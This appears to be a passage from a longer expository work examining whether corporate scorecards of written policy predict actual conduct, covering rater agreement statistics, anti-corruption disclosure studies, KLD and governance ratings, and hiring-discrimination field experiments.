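Investors appear to have valued processes more than outcomes. Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on processes had a market value about 6% higher relative to the cost of replacing their assets. Delmas and her co-authors found no significant link between market value and environmental damage. Successful companies may have had more money to spend on environmental management. Even so, a manager who saw these figures would have little reason to prioritize cutting pollution over improving the company's reports.

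SAM claimed to look beyond paperwork. Delmas and Doctori Blass (2010), in *Measuring Corporate Environmental Performance*, quote its statement that "real commitment is demonstrated by performance". They add that raters often use policies and management practices instead, because information about performance is often hard to get. In their study of 15 chemical companies, the ones with the most advanced reporting and environmental management tended to release more toxic chemicals and comply less well with environmental law. The reporting scores covered, among other things, whether the chief executive had signed the environmental policy and how many clicks it took to reach the policy from the company's home page. The sample was small and ranged from cosmetics to plastics, and companies in dirtier businesses may face more pressure to report. Even so, an investor would have picked different companies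 from this sample depending on whether she looked at reporting or at pollution.

Raters can defend their disagreement by saying that they measure different things, but only if they make clear what they are measuring. A scorecard that measures the quality of policy documents and one that measures accidents can disagree about a company without either being wrong. But if both claim to measure commitment, their disagreement is evidence that at least one of them measures it poorly.

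### Agreement between readers of the same rubric

Differences between rating firms' scores reflect both their rubrics and how their analysts apply them. To find out how much its scores depend on the analyst, a firm can have several people score the same documents independently and measure how closely they agree, which is called inter-rater reliability.

For items that readers mark in categories, such as yes or no, a common measure is Cohen's kappa. It corrects for agreement that would have happened by chance:

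κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two readers check 100 policies for a ban on retaliation. Both find a ban in 84 policies, and neither finds a ban in 4. In the other 12, each reader finds a ban in six where the other doesn't. They agree 88% of the time, but because each reader found a ban in 90 policies, chance alone would give 82% agreement (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore only 0.33 (0.06 / 0.18). If each reader had found a ban in half of the policies, the same 88% agreement would give a kappa of 0.76.

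Raw agreement is thus least informative on a saturated scorecard, where nearly every company gets the point. The 74% agreement between the researchers who coded the San Francisco charities' interviews is also raw agreement, so chance would have produced some of it.

For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between companies. Suppose that 60% of the variation comes from these differences, 15% from some readers being stricter than others, and 25% from inconsistent judgements. The intraclass correlation is then 0.60. If every reader scores every company and the rater publishes only a ranking, strictness doesn't matter, because a strict reader lowers every company's score equally. Leaving out that 15% gives 0.71 (60 / 85). A rater who publishes letter grades should use the lower figure, since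 strictness can turn a B into a C.

An average of several readers' scores is more reliable than one reader's score. With three independent readers, the variation from strictness and inconsistency falls to a third, and the intraclass correlation rises from 0.60 to 0.82. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the readers share, such as a belief that long policies are better.

Berg and colleagues reported a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters. Across the six ESG raters it was 0.55. By the usual guideline, values below 0.667 are too low even for tentative conclusions. But the six firms used different rubrics, so this figure doesn't show that analysts within any one firm disagree with each other.

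### How unreliable scores hide real relations

Random errors in a score make its relation to anything else look weaker than it is. Statisticians call this attenuation, and a simple formula gives its size:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Reliability here means the share of a measure's variation that does not come from random error. Suppose the true correlation between companies' policies and their later conduct is 0.6. The policy score has a reliability of 0.7, and the record of conduct, which misses many incidents, has a reliability of 0.5. A researcher would observe a correlation of about 0.35, which is 0.6 multiplied by the square root of 0.7 × 0.5 (about 0.59).

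A researcher could easily miss a relation this weak. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.35 at the 5% significance level, she would need about 60 companies, compared with about 20 for a correlation of 0.6. A study of a dozen companies that found no significant relation between scores and conduct would therefore be poor evidence that none exists.

If the researcher knows both reliabilities, she can recover the true correlation by dividing the observed one by 0.59, assuming the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If she measured conduct by interviewing the compliance officers who wrote the policies, someone who exaggerated on paper might exaggerate again in the interview, and the observed correlation could be too high. The correction also doesn't help if the scorecard reliably measures drafting rather than commitment.

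Low agreement between raters is not a sufficient reason to discard their scores. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that ESG scores contain real information despite the noise, especially about stock returns. They also oppose making all raters use one standard method, because it would lock in an imperfect measure, encourage companies to manipulate it and discourage research into better ones. A common method would make raters agree more even if they had learned nothing new about the companies.

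When raters disagree systematically, changing the rater can change a study's conclusion. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) examined 200 large European companies in carbon-intensive industries and measured the gap between each company's climate disclosure, as scored by the non-profit CDP, and its emissions performance. Companies in flagship stock market indexes had a wider gap, which seemed to support the theory that prominent companies adopt policies for show. That result disappeared when the researchers replaced CDP's score with an environmental score from the data company LSEG. Companies that used more renewable energy had a narrower gap with either score. The researchers tried 421 versions of their statistical model before choosing one, which makes chance findings more likely, so the result about prominent companies may have been unreliable even before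 they changed the score.

Using only one rater doesn't remove the problem entirely. *Beyond Marginal Risk* (2026) cites research on how a rating firm that changes its data and weights can alter scores it has already published, and so change the relationships researchers find. Anyone testing a scorecard against later conduct therefore needs the scores as the rater first published them.

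## Do scores predict what companies do later?

Raters can agree about a company and still be wrong about how it will behave. A more demanding test is to compare one year's scores with what the same companies did over the next few years. If high scores reflect commitment, the companies that earned them should later pay fewer bribes, release less pollution or break fewer rules than similar companies with low scores.

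Finding similar companies is difficult. An oil company meets more officials who want bribes than a software company, whatever its policy. Companies also tend to repeat their past conduct, so a score based only on last year's pollution will seem to predict next year's. Researchers therefore try to adjust for each company's circumstances and past record before concluding that a score predicts later conduct.

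### Anti-corruption policies and later corruption news

The closest test of written policy concerns bribery. In 2007 Transparency International, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against corruption, examined the websites, annual reports and sustainability reports of about 500 of the world's largest listed companies. Its investigators scored each company on 14 items worth 50 points in total:

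| Category | Points | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | 10 | A code of conduct that mentions bribery; membership of anti-corruption initiatives |
| Policy | 15 | A ban on facilitation payments (small bribes to speed up routine official work); rules on gifts |
| Management systems | 25 | Staff training; a whistleblowing channel; published figures on complaints and disciplinary action |

The investigators gave management systems half the points because they thought strategy and policy statements were easier to use as public relations. But they saw nothing from inside the companies, so even the points for systems depended on what companies chose to publish. According to Transparency International's *Most leading companies fall short of transparency expectations*, the average company scored 17 points. The organisation acknowledged that a company can report an anti-bribery system without having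 one that works, but argued that disclosure can be a strong indicator of a company's efforts.

Healy and Serafeim (2012), in *Causes and Consequences of Firms' Self-Reported Anticorruption Efforts*, tested that claim on 480 of the companies. The raw scores partly reflected where a company was based and what business it was in, so the researchers built a statistical model to predict each company's score from factors including its industry, size, auditor and share of sales made abroad, and how strictly its home country prosecuted bribery. They then subtracted the predicted score from the actual one and used the difference, called a residual, in place of the raw score. The residual shows whether a company disclosed more or less than the model predicted.

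Suppose the model predicts 30 points for an oil company and 12 for a bank. If the oil company scores 25 and the bank 20, their residuals are −5 and +8. The bank then counts as more serious about corruption, although its raw score is lower.

The model accounted for 45% of the variation in scores, and some of its estimates give reason not to treat raw scores as a measure of commitment. Converted into points, they imply that a company reporting mainly in English scored about six points higher than an otherwise similar company that did not. Transparency International's multilingual investigators may still have missed material in other languages, or companies in English-speaking countries may simply publish more. A company that had already faced prosecution for corruption also scored about six points higher than one that hadn't. Such companies may have reformed, but the difference would have moved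 them up a ranking based on raw scores.

Healy and Serafeim compared each company's residual with the number of articles linking it to corruption in major newspapers and business publications in 2008, 2009 and 2010. They adjusted for the company's total press coverage and for its corruption coverage in 2007. A company whose residual was one standard deviation (about nine points) higher had roughly 15% fewer such articles in 2008, 18% fewer in 2009 and 46% fewer in 2010, though the last estimate was less reliable. The published version, *An Analysis of Firms' Self-Reported Anticorruption Efforts* (2016), also found that companies with lower residuals had more corruption coverage later. The American Accounting Association's press release, *Yielding to corruption abroad boosts companies' local sales but not its profits*, gives the difference as 15 to 20%.

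The relation is modest and depends partly on a few heavily reported companies. Companies averaged about ten corruption articles a year, but three-quarters had six or fewer. When the researchers used logarithms to reduce the influence of extreme cases, the result for 2009 remained significant at the usual 5% level, while those for 2008 and 2010 reached only the weaker 10% level. In all three years, a company's corruption coverage in 2007 was a statistically stronger predictor of its later coverage than its residual was, although using both would have given the best prediction.

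### Sales in corrupt markets

Avoiding bad press is only indirectly related to commitment. Healy and Serafeim looked at sales, which comes closer to measuring what companies gave up for their policies. A company that refuses to pay bribes should lose some business in places where customers and officials expect them, while a company whose policy is only for show should see its sales there grow as fast as anyone else's.

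The researchers divided the regions in which companies reported sales into more and less corrupt halves, using World Bank ratings. They also divided the companies into those with residuals above and below the median. Average sales growth between 2007 and 2010 was as follows:

| | Low residual | High residual |
|---|---|---|
| Less corrupt regions | −4.3% | 0.1% |
| More corrupt regions | 14.1% | 2.6% |

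In the more corrupt regions, companies with low residuals grew 11.5 percentage points faster. In the less corrupt regions they grew 4.4 points slower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Their growth advantage was therefore 15.9 points larger in the more corrupt regions. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything about a company that speeds up or slows down its growth everywhere.

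Healy and Serafeim checked several other explanations for the gap. It was still 13.3 points when they divided each company's own regions into more and less corrupt ones. They made this comparison because companies with strong policies might avoid the most corrupt countries altogether, in which case the table would compare different sets of companies. The gap was 12.3 points among 72 companies that sold mainly commodities such as oil and metals. This check addressed the possibility that companies with strong policies sell specialised products whose sales grow more slowly in poor countries.

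The ratings covered only one year, however, so they could not show what happened when a company changed its policy. A company that planned to expand quickly in corrupt markets might have decided to promise little. In that case, the plan would have determined the policy, and the policy would not have restrained anyone. The score would still have predicted conduct, but pressing such a company to write a better policy might not have changed how it behaved.

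Slower sales growth also seems to have cost shareholders in the stricter companies very little money. As low-residual companies expanded in corrupt regions, their return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' investment) fell. Bribes may be part of the reason, since American authorities alleged that they averaged 3.2% of sales in a sample of corrupt deals by the German engineering company Siemens. Healy and Serafeim estimated that the low-residual companies' faster growth and lower returns almost exactly cancelled out, so a typical company in either group was worth about three times the book value of its equity.

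Managers may have given up more. Serafeim pointed out in the press release that companies commonly base the pay of managers abroad on sales growth, so a manager who refuses to pay a bribe may lose part of her bonus. A company that keeps to its policy despite this pressure shows some commitment. We can't tell from the evidence whether it would do the same if refusing bribes lowered the whole company's value.

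### Whether news reports measure corruption fairly

Companies and officials hide bribes, so researchers have to rely on cases that somebody discovers. Newspaper articles are useful because they don't depend on whether a country prosecutes bribery. Healy and Serafeim left out newswires and minor publications, which reduced the number of unfounded accusations and duplicate stories.

The article count still has weaknesses. It covers articles that a news database had filed under both a company's name and a subject such as bribery or financial crime, so it could include articles in which the company was a victim or a witness. The number of articles may also not reflect the amount of bribery, because one long trial can produce dozens of articles and bribes that nobody notices produce none. Investigations take years, so some of the articles from 2008 probably concerned payments made before Transparency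 International read the policies.

A more serious difficulty, which Healy and Serafeim acknowledge, is that highly rated companies could receive fewer accusations because their ratings influence how closely the press examines them, not because their employees behave better. They also cite research showing that Argentine newspapers put less government corruption on their front pages when they earned more from government advertising. Papers that depend on a company's advertising might be similarly cautious about it. The sales results are less open to this objection, because favourable press coverage would not explain why highly rated companies grew more slowly in corrupt regions in particular.

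Official penalties may be no better as a measure. Hong and Liskovich (2015) studied prosecutions under the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, the American law against bribing foreign officials. Companies considered more socially responsible paid $2.5 million less for bribery, a difference of almost half the median fine. Hong and Liskovich attribute this to a halo effect, in which a company's good reputation in one area makes prosecutors more lenient in another. If they are right, a study that measured misconduct by the size of fines would make responsible-looking companies look better behaved than they were. Discrimination records have the same problem where judges accepted an employer's grievance procedure as evidence of fair treatment.

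Researchers also disagree about what a lack of disclosure means. *Corporate Reporting on Corruption* (2015) analysed 933 sustainability reports and found that companies at greater risk of corruption reported less about it. The study casts doubt on the usefulness of voluntary anti-corruption disclosures. But Healy and Serafeim found that companies in risky industries, such as oil and construction, scored higher. The two studies used different samples and documents, which may explain the conflict. Transparency International reported that, within risky industries, Chinese, Indian and Russian companies disclosed far less than competitors from other countries.

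This disagreement affects how to interpret the main result. If companies disclose less when corruption is more tempting, and the model does not fully capture that temptation, then a low residual (a score below the model's prediction) partly reflects risk. Companies with low residuals would then receive more corruption coverage later even if they were as committed as their rivals. Healy and Serafeim adjusted for industry, home country and the countries where each company sold its goods, but not for details such as how many government contracts it sought.

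An ordinary scorecard publishes each company's score, but in this study Transparency International published only averages by country and industry, and the researchers had to keep the company ratings confidential. No company could gain publicity from its own score, so companies had less reason to write their policies to fit the rubric. A public ranking by the same method might predict conduct less well once companies had learned how to score highly. Healy and Serafeim conclude that the disclosures reflected more than empty talk, but their evidence comes from conditions that unusually favoured honest disclosure.

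### Environmental strengths and concerns

Chatterji and colleagues ran a similar test on environmental ratings. KLD, the rating firm whose strengths and concerns appeared to measure different things, marked each company yes or no on seven environmental strengths and seven concerns. The strengths included a notable pollution prevention programme, recycling and the use of clean energy. The concerns included hazardous waste, substantial emissions and trouble with regulators.

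The researchers matched these marks with government records on 588 large American companies between 1991 and 2003. They compared each year's ratings with regulatory penalties and major spills two years later, and with toxic emissions that the government would not make public for another two years. All the comparisons adjusted for company size, industry and year. They then repeated the analysis with an adjustment for the company's earlier record, to see whether KLD had noticed anything that the record alone would not have revealed. The table gives the estimated difference associated with one additional concern:

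| Outcome | Before adjusting for the earlier record | After adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic emissions | Nearly three times as high | 33% higher |
| Value of penalties | 69% higher | 50% higher |
| Penalties a year (average 1.06) | 0.17 more | 0.09 more |
| Chance of a major spill (average 14.0%) | 16.6% | 16.1% |

Concerns therefore had some predictive value, although much of their relation with emissions came from heavy polluters continuing to pollute. A company's total number of strengths was not significantly related to any of these outcomes, with or without the second adjustment.

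KLD's strengths predicted later performance poorly, even where they should have predicted it best. Companies praised for preventing pollution later had slightly lower emissions and penalties, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Those praised for well-maintained plants had significantly fewer major spills, while those praised for beneficial products and services had higher emissions, more penalties and more spills than similar companies. Companies praised for their communications later had lower penalties, perhaps because they behaved better or because regulators thought well of them. With 14 marks and several outcomes, some of these results are probably due to chance. Of the 52 statistically significant relations between individual marks and outcomes, 18 were in the wrong direction.

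Policy scorecards consist almost entirely of what KLD would call strengths. A company earns points for having a whistleblowing policy or a pollution programme, and usually loses none for ignoring it. KLD's concerns were closer to a record of conduct. Since the concerns predicted later harm and the strengths did not, a rubric that rewards good policies may be measuring the less informative of the two. Many researchers subtracted KLD's concerns from its strengths, which can hide this problem. Companies with more strengths also tended to have more concerns, and a net score of zero could describe a company with five of each or a company with none.

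The test is limited evidence that strengths don't predict later conduct. All the outcomes were harmful, so it could not show whether strengths predict achievements such as a cleaner product. The records covered only facilities in the United States. KLD's yes-or-no marks were also crude, and random error in a score weakens its correlation with other measures. *Assessing the Concurrent Validity of the Revised Kinder, Lydenberg, and Domini Corporate Social Performance Indicators* found that KLD's newer continuous scores had better measurement properties than its yes-or-no scores. Some companies also improved after receiving poor KLD ratings, which would make concerns look less predictive than they otherwise would.

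Other research with KLD's data suggests that strengths and concerns have different causes. *Corporate Social Performance* (2017), a review of 100 studies, found that the demographic make-up of top management teams was associated with more strengths but not with fewer concerns. If a change in leadership can add strengths without reducing concerns, strengths are a poor guide to whether a company has stopped causing harm.

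#### How much the ratings added to public records

A rater that studies both a company's record and its management should predict at least as well as someone who has only the record. Chatterji and his co-authors proved this formally for a rater that gives each kind of evidence its best weight. KLD did not meet that standard. A model that used past emissions, company size and industry accounted for 83.1% of the variation in emissions. Adding all 14 KLD marks raised the figure to 83.2%, while using them in place of past emissions reduced it to 74.5%.

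These figures are compatible with the 33% difference in emissions, because companies' emissions vary so much that a difference of a third explains little of the overall variation.

KLD also missed many of the worst polluters. It recorded a concern about substantial emissions for only 53% of the 32 companies with the highest emissions relative to their sales, though it identified 81% of the largest polluters in absolute terms. The ratings could have helped an activist choose a prominent target but would have been a poor guide for an investor looking for companies that polluted little for their size.

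Chatterji and his co-authors compare their result with many studies of expert judgement. In fields from medical diagnosis to college admissions, simple formulas based on objective information almost always predict better than experts who combine the same information with their own impressions. The researchers recommend that raters give past performance much more weight.

That advice suits a rater who wants to predict pollution, but it doesn't solve the problem of measuring commitment. Past emissions predict future emissions partly because factories last for decades. A company with an old smelter will probably pollute heavily next year however committed it is, and a bank will pollute little without trying.

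#### Diversity and governance at KLD

KLD's ratings did better on workforce diversity and corporate governance. *Effectiveness of the KLD Social Ratings as a Measure of Workforce Diversity and Corporate Governance*, an article in *Business & Society*, found that the ratings in both categories reflected past performance and predicted future performance. Past performance did not entirely explain the predictions, so the ratings may also have reflected differences in management that affected later performance.

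The contrast with environmental strengths may come from the type of information involved. A rater can count the women on a board from an annual report, but judging a pollution prevention programme requires knowing how engineers use it. If a diversity rating partly records who already holds senior posts, it would predict the make-up of those posts fairly well, since directors and executives tend to stay for several years. That kind of prediction is weaker evidence about a score for written promises on diversity. The KLD findings do show that results for one subject don't necessarily apply to another, even when the same firm produces the ratings.

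### Commercial governance ratings

Corporate governance is how shareholders and directors control a company's managers. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, several firms began selling governance ratings to investors and making strong claims for them. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), which also advises investors on voting at company meetings, said its ratings could have helped some investment managers avoid the huge losses at Enron and other companies.

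Daines, Gow and Larcker (2008), in *Rating the Ratings*, tested ratings from four firms as they stood at the end of 2005. They covered between 1,565 and 6,714 American companies for each rater. The raters worked in very different ways:

| Rater | Main evidence and method |
|---|---|
| ISS | Public filings and company surveys; a weighted formula of about 64 items on boards, bylaws, pay and other arrangements |
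| GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) | Hundreds of questions with the answer yes, no or not disclosed, weighted by investors' interest |
| The Corporate Library | Analysts' own judgement of boards, pay, takeover defences and accounting, expressed as a grade from A to F |
| Audit Integrity | Statistical analysis of financial accounts, with some governance data, to detect signs of fraud |

The ratings had little in common. ISS's and GMI's scores correlated at 0.48, but the other five pairs all correlated below 0.08. Daines and his co-authors then looked at what happened to the companies over roughly the next two years, including accounting restatements (corrections to published financial results) and class-action lawsuits, in which a group of people sues together. They also examined profitability, market value relative to assets, and share returns.

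ISS's main score had almost no predictive value. It had no reliable relation with restatements in the main analysis. Companies with higher scores faced more lawsuits, but this no longer held after adjusting for size, share price movements and similar factors. GMI's score predicted restatements weakly, and lawsuits only after such adjustments. The Corporate Library's grades were weakly related to share returns, but their relation with lawsuits disappeared after the adjustments.

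Audit Integrity's score was the best predictor. Companies it rated higher went on to have fewer restatements of their accounts, fewer lawsuits, higher profitability and better share returns. The worst-rated tenth had returns about 0.86% a month lower than their exposure to common market risks would explain. The score was based mostly on companies' accounts, so its success fits the finding that KLD's records of harm predicted better than its praise for good management. But the comparison is a little unfair to the other raters, because a score designed to find suspicious accounts should be good at predicting restatements.

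Even a statistically significant relation was of limited practical use. For restatements, the researchers tried to classify 1,489 companies, of which 108 later restated their results. They first used ordinary financial information and then added GMI's rating, flagging any company whose estimated chance of a restatement was above 10%:

| | Financial information only | With GMI's rating added |
|---|---|---|
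| Companies flagged | 98 | 240 |
| Flagged companies that restated | 11 | 28 |
| Share of flagged companies that restated | 11.2% | 11.7% |
| Restating companies missed | 97 | 80 |
| All companies classified correctly | 87.6% | 80.4% |

With the rating added, the model flagged 17 more of the companies that restated and 125 more that did not. The share of flagged companies that went on to restate hardly changed. Predicting that no company would restate would have been right 92.7% of the time. That prediction would be useless to an investor who badly wants to avoid such companies and doesn't mind passing over some good ones, but the rating could have helped her. However, Daines and his co-authors tested the model on the same companies they had used to build it, so it would probably perform worse on new ones.

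Of these scores, ISS's most resembles a scorecard of written policy, because it relied heavily on formal arrangements such as bylaws and board composition. According to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance*, companies could hire ISS to help them improve their scores, which may have made the scores less informative. The weighting may also have weakened the score, because ISS based it on each item's correlation with past performance, and a formula fitted to past data can fail on new data.

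Changes to ISS's formula may have added noise to its scores. Takeover defences, the rules that make a company harder to buy against its managers' wishes, usually stay the same for years. The Corporate Library's marks for them correlated at 0.94 between 2005 and 2006, but ISS's correlated at only 0.25. Daines and his co-authors suspect that ISS had changed its method more than the companies had changed their defences. ISS also did not seem to rely much on its scores when making voting recommendations. A company with a score one standard deviation higher was only about six percentage points more likely to get a favourable recommendation on a proposal.

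Some of the evidence is more favourable to lists of formal arrangements. When Daines and his co-authors restricted the analysis to companies that all four firms had rated, higher ISS scores did predict fewer restatements. The Corporate Library's separate checklist of best practices, which the firm left out of its overall grade, also had some ability to predict restatements. Both results come from a large set of tests, a few of which would probably have been favourable by chance.

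Restatements are also an ambiguous measure, because a company with careful auditors may find and correct errors that a careless company would miss. Lawsuits depend partly on whether lawyers expect to win money. Daines and his co-authors anticipated that raters would object to their choice of model or outcomes, and replied that a rater that knows the right model should publish it and regularly report how well its ratings predict outcomes. Larcker raised a more basic question with the Stanford Graduate School of Business, in *How Good Are Commercial Corporate Governance Ratings*, about whether anyone can measure governance without talking to the companies. The same question applies to judging companies by their published policies.

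### Which policies carry the most information

A total score can predict poorly even if some of its items are informative, because the others dilute them. Healy and Serafeim checked for this by repeating their analysis with only the 25 points for management systems. The growth gap in corrupt regions rose slightly, from 15.9 to 17.4 percentage points, and the results for corruption news were similar to those for the full score. Transparency International's investigators may have been right to trust systems more than statements of principle, but the difference was small, probably because companies that published information about their systems also tended to publish statements of principle.

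The sociologists Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) found clearer differences between policies. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, they combined a survey of 708 private American workplaces with the staff figures by race and sex that those workplaces reported to the federal government between 1971 and 2002. They could then see how the shares of white women, black women and black men in management changed after an employer adopted a particular practice.

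They compared practices with different purposes. Diversity training is meant to reduce managers' bias, as is evaluating managers partly on their diversity record. Networking and mentoring programmes are meant to make women and minority staff less isolated. Affirmative action plans, diversity committees and full-time diversity staff make somebody responsible for results.

Making somebody responsible for diversity led to the broadest increases in the diversity of managers. Mentoring and networking had modest effects, and training and evaluations were the least effective. All four worked better where somebody was also responsible for diversity. An employer that appoints a diversity committee may already be more determined to change than one that buys a training course, which may explain some of the difference. The committee would then be a better sign of commitment for a rater, even if it did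 not cause all of the improvement.

A rubric that gives one point for each of the seven practices would miss these differences. An employer with training, evaluations and a networking programme would get three points, and so would one with an affirmative action plan, a committee and a full-time diversity officer. The study suggests that the second employer is more likely to have a diverse group of managers a few years later. A rater could improve the rubric by giving more weight to practices that research has linked to results, or extra credit for training only when somebody is responsible for following it up.

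Such weights would be better for predicting outcomes than for judging commitment, because a committed employer may pay for training that doesn't work. They could also become outdated if companies began to create diversity committees just to earn the extra points.

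## Experiments that compare stated policy with treatment of people

When an employer rejects a qualified applicant because of her race, the rejection usually doesn't appear in news reports or court records, and she may never learn the reason. Researchers can avoid this problem by arranging applications to the company themselves, choosing who applies and what each application says. They can then observe the company's practice without relying on its reports or on complaints.

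The usual method is the correspondence test, in which a researcher sends fictitious job applications to real vacancies and counts how many employers phone or write back. The researcher randomly assigns each application a name that most readers associate with a particular race or sex, so the groups have the same qualifications on average. If employers contact one group clearly more often, they must be responding to the name. Staff figures can't show this, because a company with few Black employees may have had few Black applicants.

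### Job advertisements that promise diversity

Kang, DeCelles and colleagues (2016) used this method in *Whitened Résumés* to test a very short written policy, the line in a job advertisement that says the employer values diversity. Some job seekers "whiten" their applications by removing clues to their race. A Black applicant might replace a distinctive first name with an initial and a middle name, and leave out his membership of a Black student association. The researchers sent 1,600 fictitious résumés from Black and Asian applicants to employers in 16 American metropolitan areas, varying how much each one revealed about the applicant's race.

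About 25% of the Black applicants who hid both kinds of clue to their race got a callback, compared with 10% of those who hid neither. For Asian applicants, the figures were 21% and 11.5%. According to the University of Toronto, applicants who left their race visible did significantly worse whether or not the employer claimed to be pro-diversity.

The employers wrote their own advertisements, so the comparison can't show whether adding a line about diversity would change how a given employer behaves. But a scorecard reader mainly wants to know whether employers that make the promise treat people better than those that don't. In this test they did not, though a small difference could have gone undetected. A rater who gave a point for the promise would have learned little about who gets a callback.

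Job seekers were less likely to whiten their résumés for employers that advertised their support for diversity. Suppose half of Black applicants whiten their résumés for an ordinary employer and a quarter do so for a pro-diversity one. If both employers call back 25% of whitened résumés and 10% of the others, Black applicants have a 17.5% chance of a callback at the ordinary employer and about 13.8% at the pro-diversity one. The applicants who trusted the promise are worse off, although both employers treat any given résumé the same way. A high published score could similarly mislead job seekers if they took it to mean that they could safely be open about themselves.

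### Measuring discrimination company by company

An experiment that sends one or two applications to each employer can measure average discrimination, but it can't show which companies discriminate more. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, designed a much larger experiment to compare companies. They chose 108 employers from the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, counting some subsidiaries separately. They aimed to apply for 125 entry-level jobs at each company, each in a different county, so that no single manager or town would dominate the result.

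The researchers sent each job up to eight applications, in pairs a day or two apart. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively Black first name and the other a distinctively white one, meaning that more than 90% of people with that name were of that race. Software randomly chose the rest of each application, including a local high school and two or three relevant jobs with nearby employers. The researchers sent more than 83,000 applications between 2019 and 2021 and recorded whether the employer tried to contact the applicant within 30 days.

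Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. This gap of 2.1 percentage points is proportionally smaller than most earlier experiments found, perhaps because very large employers discriminate less. The gap also varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies that discriminated most accounted for 46% of the contacts Black applicants lost, while the fifth that discriminated least accounted for under 5%.

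Even with about a thousand applications per company, chance has a large effect on the measured gap. Kline and colleagues reduced this effect by pulling each company's figure towards the average for all companies, and pulling harder where the figure was less certain. The simplest version of the calculation is:

estimated gap = w × company's measured gap + (1 − w) × average gap

w = variance of true gaps between companies / (that variance + squared standard error of the company's gap)

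The true gaps had a standard deviation of 1.9 points. If a company's measured gap is 6 points with a standard error of 1.9, w is 0.5 and the estimate is 4 points (half of 6 plus half of the 2-point average). If the standard error is twice as large, w is 0.2 and the estimate is 2.8 points. The researchers preferred a more flexible version that makes smaller corrections to very large gaps, because a few companies seemed to discriminate far more than the rest. This version reduced the largest gap only from 9.5 points to about 8.4.

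They also looked for companies they could confidently say discriminated at all. For 23 of the 108, chance would produce a gap as large as the measured one no more than 2.57% of the time if the company treated both groups alike. The researchers estimated that at most 39% of the companies, or about 42, did not discriminate against Black applicants. Chance alone would give about one of those 42 a result this extreme (42 × 0.0257 ≈ 1.1), so about one of the 23 probably did not discriminate. Under more cautious assumptions, the researchers could still identify 20 companies.

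The gaps were also fairly stable. Predictions of each company's gap from the first three of the experiment's five rounds had a correlation of 0.7 with the gaps in the last two, after allowing for random error. A correspondence test can therefore provide a reasonably reliable record of practice to check a scorecard against.

### Which companies had smaller gaps

Racial gaps were smaller at more profitable companies, at federal contractors and at companies that recruited centrally. The researchers identified central recruiting by checking whether callbacks came from the same phone numbers. These are associations, and companies that recruit centrally may differ in many other ways. But they suggest that a company's procedures, and who checks that people follow them, may matter more than its promises. At the time of the experiment, the government could audit federal contractors' employment practices,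 fine them and, in some cases, end their contracts. Outside inspection and penalties like these should make a promise harder to fake.

Contractor status was still a poor predictor of how much any one company discriminated. Eight of the 23 companies on the list were federal contractors, including the one with the largest gap in the experiment. A rater who gave full marks to companies subject to audit would have given that company full marks.

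Industry explained about half of the variation between companies. Six of the eight car dealers and car service companies were on the list of 23, while banks had small gaps on average. Anyone comparing policy scores with these gaps would need to adjust for industry, because banks may also employ more people to write policies than car dealers do.

A scorecard can also fail this kind of test because companies do not differ in the treatment it is meant to predict. Kline and colleagues found no significant penalty for applicants who listed a high school club for lesbian, gay, bisexual, transgender or queer students, and no evidence that companies differed in how they treated these applicants, although the estimates were less precise than those for race. If large employers treat these applicants alike at the first stage of hiring, even a perfect measure of commitment could not predict differences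 in callbacks. Scorecards like the Corporate Equality Index would need a different test, such as how companies treat gay and transgender people once they work there.

### How a policy changes the way people judge evidence

The experiments so far concern the company's behaviour, but a policy can also affect the person assessing the company. Kaiser, Major and colleagues (2013), in *Presumed Fair*, ran six experiments on what they call diversity structures, such as policies, training programmes and awards. Participants learned about a company, and some saw an indication that it promoted diversity while others saw something neutral, such as a general mission statement. They then judged how fairly the company treated women or minorities, or whether a complaint against it was valid.

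| Participants | Sign of support for diversity | What they rated | Average with the sign | Average without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 243 White adults | Diversity statement | Fairness to minorities (1–7) | 4.63 | 4.33 |
| 66 White men | Managers' training on women's success | Willingness to side with women suing over hiring (1–7) | 2.57 | 3.23 |
| 39 White male students | Diversity statement and training | Presence of sex discrimination (1–10) | 6.85 | 8.53 |
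| 55 White men | Place on a magazine's list of best companies | Validity of women's lawsuit (1–7) | 4.22 | 4.87 |
| 150 White adults | Diversity statement | Validity of a Black employee's claim (1–7) | 4.35 | 4.79 |
| 53 White managers | Thinking about their own company's diversity efforts | Validity of a Black employee's claim (1–7) | 3.50 | 4.86 |

The student experiment comes closest to a rater's work. The students played consultants reviewing the pay of ten men and ten women. On average the men and women had the same job level, seniority, education and motivation, but the women earned $41,800 and the men $51,600. Students who had read about the company's diversity policies were less inclined to call this discrimination. They remembered the pay gap as being at least as large as the other students did, so the policies seem to have changed how they interpreted the gap, not whether they noticed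 it.

In the hiring experiment, the company chose seven men and three women for interview from 20 men and 20 women with identical qualifications. The women's interview rate was 43% of the men's, well below the 80% that American law uses as a rule of thumb for detecting unfair selection. Men who had read that managers took a course called "Fostering Women's Success" were less willing to side with women who sued than men who had read about a course called "Fostering Employee Success", although both groups recalled the shortlist about equally well.

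The experiment with the magazine list bears directly on scorecards. Participants read a shortened *New York Times* article about a real lawsuit in which women accused the drug company Novartis of paying and promoting them less than men. For half of the participants, the article included a sentence in which the company's lawyer pointed out that *Working Mother* magazine had named Novartis one of the 100 best companies for ten years in a row. That sentence made the women's case seem weaker. Kaiser and colleagues note that such awards often depend on human resources departments' reports about their own companies, with little checking. In *Insidious procedures* (Kirby, Kaiser and Major, 2015), participants examined fair or unfair personnel procedures at a company with either a diversity award or an unrelated one. According to the article's full title, diversity awards "legitimize unfair organizational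 practices".

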